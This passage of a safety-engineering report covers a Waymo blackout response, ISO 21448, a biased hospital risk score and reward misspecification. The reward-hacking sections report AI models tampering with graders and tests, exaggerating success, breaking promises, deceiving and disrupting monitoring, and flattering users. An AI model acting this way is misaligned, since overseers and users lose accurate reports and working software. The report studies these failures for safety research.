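Both changes address blackouts, but an earthquake or a telephone network failure could also make many cars ask for help at once. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said that after a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the agency's rulemaking to address. The city disagreed, and wants companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size, consult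 local agencies about them, and test them in joint exercises. City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing in March and doubted that its promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles, its most significant update since 2018 according to the California State Assembly (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order vehicles out of an emergency zone, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that vehicles have two minutes to leave. The rules also set licensing and training standards for remote staff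 and require more reporting of immobilised vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. They are only partly a response to the blackout, since they also implement AB 1777, a 2024 state law.

These rules mainly address the delays that emergency crews faced. Training remote staff doesn't ensure that there are enough of them. But a company whose cars are stuck waiting for an answer would struggle to meet the two-minute limit, which gives it an indirect reason to prevent a backlog.

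The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later, stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, ABC7 San Francisco reported in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

The state has nevertheless let Waymo grow. In August, the company received approval to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). The CPUC (2026) had first asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during disruptions. In a dispute separate from the blackout, the DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving in November, after several incidents on freeways around San Francisco,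 until the company corrects the problems (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway driving across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### ISO 21448 and hazards without faults

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise without a fault. Its older safety standard, ISO 26262, dates from 2011 and covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could control the hazard. Higher ratings require a stricter development process. But a system can meet ISO 26262 and still be unsafe because it does its job poorly.

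ISO 21448 covers this second problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It came out as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. It complements ISO 26262, which covers hazards such as a lidar unit that stops working. ISO 21448 applies when the lidar works but the software mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle.

The newer standard calls the weakness a "functional insufficiency". This can be a gap in the specification, such as Uber's failure to account for people crossing the road outside crosswalks, or a limit on performance, such as unreliable recognition. The weakness becomes dangerous when a "triggering condition" occurs, such as someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to drive well on its own.

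ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. (The 2022 edition says "hazardous" instead of "unsafe".)

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers know the scenario, and the vehicle handles it, such as one car crossing at one dark signal | Developers know the scenario, and the vehicle may cause harm in it, such as a pedestrian crossing away from a crossing in front of Uber's car |
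| **Unknown** | Nobody has considered the scenario, but the vehicle would handle it | Nobody has considered the scenario, and the vehicle would cause harm in it |

The aim is to make both unsafe areas acceptably small. For known unsafe scenarios, developers can improve the function or restrict where and when it operates, and then test the result. They first have to find the unknown ones through analysis, simulation and long road tests, and they have to keep watching for new ones after the vehicle is on sale.

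Much of the Tempe crash belongs in the known unsafe area, because Uber was training its operators to handle such pedestrians. Searching longer for unknown scenarios would not have fixed a hazard the company already knew about.

The hardest part of the standard is showing that few unknown unsafe scenarios remain, because developers can't count what they haven't found. They can drive a long way and see what happens, but very long distances prove surprisingly little. If harmful events occur independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

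e^(−rn).

This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. Uber's cars had travelled the 11.2-mile Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash. If every trip was a full loop, they had driven 560,000 miles on it. Even without a fatal crash, that distance could only have ruled out a rate worse than about one per 190,000 miles. A significant change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

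Fixing each problem as it appears may not help much either. Suppose a car is unsafe in 1,000 scenarios, each of which comes up once in 100 million miles. Together they cause harm about once every 100,000 miles. A test of a million miles would reveal about ten of them, and fixing all ten would make the car only about 1% safer. Simulation can cover far more miles, but only with scenarios that its designers thought to include or that its software can generate.

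The blackout exposes a further weakness in counting miles. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, and the company already knew about dark signals and small outages. The formula assumes that one car's trouble is independent of another's, but in the blackout hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason, and their requests delayed one another. A smaller fleet with the same software and the same number of remote staff might have avoided a backlog. Putting more cars on the road can therefore make a previously safe scenario unsafe.

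## A hospital risk score that predicted cost accurately and need badly

The software in the Tempe crash wrongly predicted where a person would go. A system can also do harm by accurately predicting the wrong quantity. American health systems used a commercial risk score with this flaw to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the score favoured White patients over equally ill Black patients.

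The extra care came from high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Because places are expensive, health systems rely on software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates at the time, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

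### What the score predicted

The score predicted a patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race. Health systems treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

The manufacturer had sensible reasons to predict cost. Sicker people receive more care on average, insurers already record its cost, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Most of the industry did the same. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used scores in 2016, including this one, and also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

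At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme. For each patient above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They linked each score to the patient's insurance claims and health records for the following year to compare it with costs and illness. Their main measure of illness was the number of active chronic conditions, and they also used laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

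They then checked the score's calibration. A score *R* is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome *Y* if patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White].

The answer depends on which outcome is used as *Y*. The score did well when the outcome was cost, since Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients had costs of $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

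The score predicted illness badly. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Their average blood sugar, on the standard long-term measure for diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points higher. In earlier research, a difference of that size was associated with 30% higher mortality.

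The score could predict cost accurately and need badly because patients with the same illnesses did not all receive the same amount of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than White patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that annual spending is $3,000 per condition in one group and $2,400 in another. A patient correctly predicted to cost $12,000 would then have four conditions in the first group and five in the second. Leaving race out of the inputs does not solve this, because past costs and procedures reflect how much care a patient managed to get.

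Obermeyer and colleagues review likely reasons for the difference in spending, but they did not establish its cause. Insured people can still struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, especially if they are poor. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the health system. Black patients in the study also had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

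### Why the usual tests found nothing

Developers normally test a model on data they held back from training. Here those data recorded cost, so the test could show only how well the score predicted cost. A more accurate cost model would have reproduced the difference in spending more closely. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), a paper on how to interpret AI predictions, makes the general point that predicting a recorded target well does not show that the target represents what people care about.

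Checking for racial bias might not have revealed the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that an initial evaluation using cost suggested the score was well calibrated across racial groups. Counting patients could have been just as reassuring, because Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients.

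Comparing the illnesses of Black and White patients with the same score revealed the problem, but this required a measure of health that was not based on spending. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person has committed, from those that people could measure but often don't for practical reasons. Health needs are mostly of the second kind, and this hospital's records already contained much of the information needed to measure them.

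But chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of need. They count only if a doctor has diagnosed them, so patients who get less care may have illnesses missing from their records. That would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Health systems would ideally choose patients by how much the programme would improve their health, but this is harder to estimate than how ill they are. The study assumes, as the health systems do, that the sickest patients would benefit most.

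### What changed with a different target

To estimate the effect of the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation behind this much-quoted figure did not retrain the score. It used patients' actual conditions, which are unknown when a model makes its prediction, and it never brought in sicker White patients from below the cut-off. The figure is easy to misread, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, attributes the whole increase to changing the prediction target from cost to illness.

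In a separate experiment on the choice of target, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
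|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, and the model still identified many of the most expensive patients. Even for a health system that mainly wants to save money, avoidable cost is arguably a better target than total cost, because care management aims to prevent medical crises and can increase spending on primary care and help at home.

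The experiment also amounts to a replacement test, because the new cost model had the same kind of inputs and the same target as the original and also selected few Black patients. The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build improvements into a later version of the score.

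### The unsafe control action

In STPA terms, the loss is that seriously ill people get worse without help that could have kept them well. The hazard is that the programme passes over patients who are as ill as those it takes. The score and its cut-offs act as a controller, because they determine which patients become candidates. The unsafe control action is of the "not given" type:

*The scoring system does not put a patient forward for extra care when the patient is as ill as others whom it puts forward.*

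The controller's process model used each patient's predicted cost to represent need. This assumed that equally ill people cost the same to treat. Feedback from the next year's claims could not correct the assumption, because it showed only that the cost predictions were right. The valve indicator at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw.

Doctors also influenced who entered the programme and could have compensated for the score, but the study offers little evidence that they did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have given 26.9%. Doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on factors such as where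 a patient received care, and the system did not prompt them to consider anyone below the 55th percentile.

Reversing the unsafe control action gives a constraint that a hospital can test:

*Patients with the same score must be equally ill on average, whatever their race, by a measure that does not depend on spending.*

An analyst could have written this before 2019, because researchers had known for at least two decades that less money goes to Black patients than to other patients with the same needs. But the analyst would have had to ask whether cost meant the same thing for every group, and STPA only prompts the more general question of how the process model could be wrong.

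### Work on prediction targets since 2019

Researchers have since developed ways to examine a target before a hospital relies on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) re-examines the choice between total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. It reports that a method called AEquity can identify the least biased of these three targets using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A hospital could therefore run such a check early and with little data, although the method can only compare targets that somebody has thought of and recorded.

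*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test for finished models. A model should predict its intended target better than it predicts something else, such as race or another sensitive attribute. If it doesn't, the developers need to reconsider what they trained it to predict, even if it passes fairness tests. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the test can show that a target is wrong but not that it is right.

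Even a medically sound target can mislead if hospitals record it for only some patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that use electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. When the data include only selected patients, part of the target can look predictable among them even though the electrocardiogram reveals little about it. A good test result can therefore be deceptive for a different reason than in the 2019 case, where the hospital had costs for everyone.

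A target can also suit one use and not another. *From Data to Wisdom* discusses forecasts of medical spending that insurers use to set prices and financial reserves. Insurers need to know cost for those purposes, but the same forecast can be inappropriate for deciding who would benefit from more care. A hospital therefore has to re-examine the target whenever it finds a new use for a model.

### What the rules require

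A 2024 federal rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through these tools. According to *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, the rule covers tools that assess health or recommend care, so it probably includes care management scores. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from using them.

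This duty to look for tools depends on a tool's inputs, not on what it predicts. It would have covered the 2019 score only because the score used age and sex. It would not cover a similar score that left those out as well, though the general ban on discrimination still would.

Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that changing priorities and a reorganisation at the health department had made enforcement uncertain. In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule concerning gender identity, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

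A second set of federal requirements is about to end. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, since January 2025, developers of certified health record software that offered a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, training data, validation and known risks. A buyer who read these disclosures, often called "model cards", might have noticed that a tool for finding patients in need had been validated only against cost. On 26 October 2026, ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that removes the requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to reduce burdens on developers and providers and support innovation. Most of the rule takes effect in late December.

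Neither set of requirements obliges a hospital to compare a score with a direct measure of illness, though voluntary guidance comes closer. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) offers health systems sample contract clauses and an equity checklist to complete before buying a tool. Runquist argues that health system leaders have the most direct influence over whether AI narrows or widens disparities.

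## Reward misspecification, from a boat race to coding agents

The hospital score predicted the wrong quantity but could not act to raise it, as a system trained by reinforcement learning can. In this form of training, a program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to do more of whatever earned a high reward. If the reward is higher for some unwanted behaviour than for the behaviour the designers wanted, training makes the unwanted behaviour more common. Researchers call this flaw reward misspecification and behaviour that exploits it reward hacking.

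### A boat that never finished its race

The best-known early example, which harmed nobody, is an agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

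The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

As Krakovna and colleagues explain, the targets were a "shaping reward", a small reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change the best strategy unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a value Φ to every position and pays the agent the change in value when it moves from position *s* to position *s′*:

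Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

These rewards add up to zero around a closed loop, so a circling boat would lose on the way back what it had gained on the way out. The CoastRunners targets, by contrast, gave points again on every lap. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the formula needs a discount factor.

Even a slight reward for an intermediate step can have this effect. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the final goal gives a far larger reward than the step before it, but an agent that reaches the goal then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. It therefore averages less reward than an agent that stays at the intermediate step and keeps collecting small rewards.

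The boat easily passes the replacement test. The game and the training algorithm both worked, and another agent trained on the same score would probably have learned to circle too. OpenAI thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling.

### How training turns a score into a habit

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models, especially for programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

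Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. Three honest attempts fail the tests and score 0. The fourth alters the tests so that they always pass, and scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the fourth attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. The algorithm uses only the scores, so it reinforces the tampering as much as it would have reinforced a correct program in its place.

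The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour grows under GRPO. If the behaviour appears in a fraction π of attempts and has an average advantage *Ā*, each batch of training raises its log-weight, which determines how likely it is, by

Δθ = κη · π · *Ā*,

where κη is a constant of the training recipe. At the same advantage, a behaviour that appears in one attempt in ten therefore gains ten times as much per batch as one that appears in one in a hundred. A loophole that the model almost never finds barely grows at first, and can spread quickly once it is common. According to the report, a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning and its scoring advantage together predict its later growth better than prevalence alone.

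Training can also strengthen traits that merely accompany a high score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E[*w* · Δ*z*]/*w̄*.

Here *z* is how strongly an attempt shows a trait, and *w* is the factor by which training changes that attempt's probability. The first term, selection, is positive whenever the trait tends to accompany high rewards, whether or not it helps to earn them. The second term covers changes in the trait itself. In one experiment, the researchers tracked a model's internal features while training it with GRPO on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which training moved it, though the size and course of the change differed between features.

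*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The company then used some of those answers to train new models, which reinforced the tendency.

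### Why a flawed reward can look harmless

A small example shows how a reward can work well for a long time before it does damage. Suppose the value of an agent's work depends on how much effort it puts into speed and how much into care:

true value = √speed + √care.

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. The reward measures only √speed. The agent has ten units of effort, and at the start it uses one on speed and one on care.

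| Stage | Speed | Care | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Half the spare effort goes to speed | 5 | 1 | 2.24 | 3.24 |
| All the spare effort goes to speed | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Half a unit moves from care to speed | 9.5 | 0.5 | 3.08 | 3.79 |
| The last half unit moves too | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

While the agent has spare effort, its reward and the true value rise by equal amounts, so a developer who compared the two during this period would find a perfect match. Once the spare effort runs out, the agent can raise its reward only by taking effort from care. The reward keeps rising, but the true value falls from 4 to 3.16.

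This is an example of Goodhart's law, which in its usual form holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Speed was a good measure of the work's value as long as the agent did not have to sacrifice anything else for it.

A weak optimiser might never get past the third row, and the flaw would then stay hidden. A stronger one, or a longer training run, would reach the last row. The damage also accelerates. Taking the first half unit from care lowers true value by 0.21, and taking the second lowers it by another 0.63.

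Comparing the end with the beginning would not reveal the problem either, because 3.16 is still better than 2. The best use of the ten units is five on each, which gives a true value of 4.47. But the reward for that split is only 2.24, so training would steer the agent away from it.

### When an incomplete reward must eventually do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this kind of example into a general result. In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and the reward covers only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. They make several assumptions:

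- People always prefer more of each attribute, and their utility changes continuously.
- The reward rises with every attribute it covers and ignores the rest.
- Resources are limited, so the agent can free some for one attribute by cutting another.
- The reward never changes, and the agent eventually pushes it to its highest possible value, or upwards without limit if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the reward, so the state would not be stable. This is why care ends at zero in the example above.

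The second theorem shows that the agent will eventually leave people at or below any given level of utility, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete reward of the kind described if and only if the achievable states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one. Roughly, no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while people remain equally well off. For example, if carelessness keeps increasing, more speed can't make up for it indefinitely.

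In the speed and care example, care can't go below zero, so the flawed reward still leaves people better off than they were at the start. If carelessness could also destroy customers' data or injure someone, the loss would not be limited in this way, and people could end up worse off.

The theorem gives the direction of the process but not its timing, and real developers can stop training or revise a reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that results can improve if the reward takes account of the whole state of the world, or if an incomplete reward is regularly updated. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites their work among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. In the example, stopping at nine units of speed would keep the true value at 4. But somebody would have to know to stop there, and the reward does not show where the turning point is.

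### Coding agents that exploit their graders

Programming tasks give a language model many ways to raise its score without doing the work. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found models from several developers doing this in its tests (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In some runs, OpenAI's o3 returned an answer that the scoring program had already computed. In others, it interfered with how its code was timed or altered the scoring program to give a perfect result.

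METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually reward hacked in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function there. Reviewers checked suspicious runs by hand, but their methods for finding such runs missed some cases, so the true rates may be considerably higher.

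The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race. By contrast, when METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to exploit a grader matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reprints the results.

| Added instruction, in short | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
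|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With so few runs, the differences between the rows don't show that one wording works better than another. If the true rate were 80% for every wording, a set of 20 runs would usually give between 65% and 95%. None of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour. METR cautions that the medical research story was somewhat contrived, so o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

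METR paid people more for higher scores on the same tasks, but it knows of only one person who exploited a task as the models did. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Newer models still do this. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode. The coding-tool company Cursor used another model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. That model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieving a known fix instead of working one out.

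It is unclear whether more capable models reward hack more often. In Rogero's summary, Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Results on the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models, but on SpecBench, more capable models reward hacked less. These tests differ in difficulty and in what they count as cheating, so they may not be measuring the same thing.

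Most of this evidence comes from tests, where the main damage is a misleading score. But the research group Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and found agents exaggerating their success and weakening checks on their work. It rated nearly 2% as severe. A user who relies on an exaggerated report of success may deploy faulty software, which can cause harm more directly than a false benchmark result.

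### Effects beyond the exploited task

Learning to exploit a grader may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Rogero, models that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a safety check that only involved chatting with the model could have missed the behaviour.

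The study also tested "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model then learns to exploit the grader as a way of following instructions instead of defying them, and the wider effects shrink. Rogero calls it one of the more successful countermeasures, but notes that it has gaps and that researchers don't fully understand why it works.

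Good behaviour can spread too. In 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to reward beneficial traits improved models on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended to subjects not used in training and persisted when people tried to undermine them. The danger therefore comes mainly from what the reward favours rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

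### Models that aim at the grader

A model may score well because it does what its users and developers want, or because it works out what the grader will reward and does that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what people want. In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues told them apart by changing what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

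The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of Python code, such as single quotation marks, and an OpenAI leadership that preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers called the model "reward-seeking" if the copies' code followed the grader's supposed preference. The documents described only what people and graders preferred, not how models behaved, so that the copies could not just imitate what they had read.

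If *R* is the share of programs that use a certain style, the study measures the gap between the two copies as

logit *R*(grader prefers the style) − logit *R*(the other side prefers it),

where logit *p* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In both cases the opposing party prefers the alternative style. The logit scale keeps results comparable when a style was already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for o3 that included no safety training. They set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, users of language models and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The increase was clear on some evaluations but small or uncertain on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

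They also tested honesty, using documents that claimed either that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
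|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion, so the difference came mostly from a sharp drop when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could pass an honesty test simply because it had worked out that the test rewarded honesty.

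The method's results call for some caution. The researchers tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the leadership or users. It generally identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. It did detect a difference in two models that had learned to reward hack during training by another organisation, Redwood Research. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

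The trend over training comes from a single run of one family of models, on mostly short tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have become less reward-seeking than o3 did, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs effectively. Højmark and colleagues had warned that this ambiguity would make a negative result on a new model hard to interpret.

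One possible reason training runs differ is the variety of their tasks. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A trick that exploits one loophole increases reward in only a hundredth of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader scores highly can increase it throughout. With enough variety, that habit can become more common than the tricks, even if it is much rarer at the start.

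Researchers are now trying to measure such pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several models and training set-ups. The aim is to help developers find and remove the pressure that makes an unwanted trait spread.

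### Repairing the reward

In STPA terms, the grader is a controller, and its scores are commands that change the model. The unsafe control action is of the "given" type:

*The grader gives a high score to an attempt that bypassed the task.*

The grader's process model equates passing the tests with solving the problem, which is wrong whenever an agent can pass them without solving it. One remedy, which METR recommends, is to use a monitor to find exploits and then correct the scoring function. This helps, but other loopholes may remain. Rogero reports that when developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

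Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating is simpler but riskier, because the monitor then becomes part of the reward. An exploit the monitor misses still earns a high score, so training can favour concealment. METR cites OpenAI research in which models trained this way sometimes cheated in ways that were harder to detect. Similar loopholes can arise when people do the scoring, as with the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

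It is harder to train a model out of reward-seeking than out of a particular trick. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward can earn the same reward as one that tries to do what the user intended. Adding training tasks does not separate the two unless the reward and the intention differ on some task and the grader favours the intention.

### Whether these agents work as built

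Developers built the coding agents' training to strengthen whatever behaviour scored well, and it did. METR saw models from several companies exploit their graders, so the behaviour is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A retrained o3 would probably do the same, so by the replacement test the models were functioning as built.

Unlike the boat-racing agent, the coding agents were told "Do not cheat," which makes the verdict less simple. That instruction is a requirement of the task, so an agent that tampers with the scoring has failed under Leveson's definition of failure.

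Whether the grader worked as built also varies from case to case. If an exploit relies on a bug in the grader, a version without the bug would have blocked it. If the developers left the answers where the model could reach them, the grader may have met every requirement they wrote.

These agents therefore function "as built" in only one of the three senses, the one about code and training. They do not behave as their designers intended, and they meet their specification only if it leaves out the user's instructions. An investigator who records only that the model disobeyed may overlook the reward that trained it to disobey, and the next model trained on that reward is likely to disobey too.

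## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

People can supply a training reward, just as software did in the boat race and the coding tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It had trained the update partly on users' ratings. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

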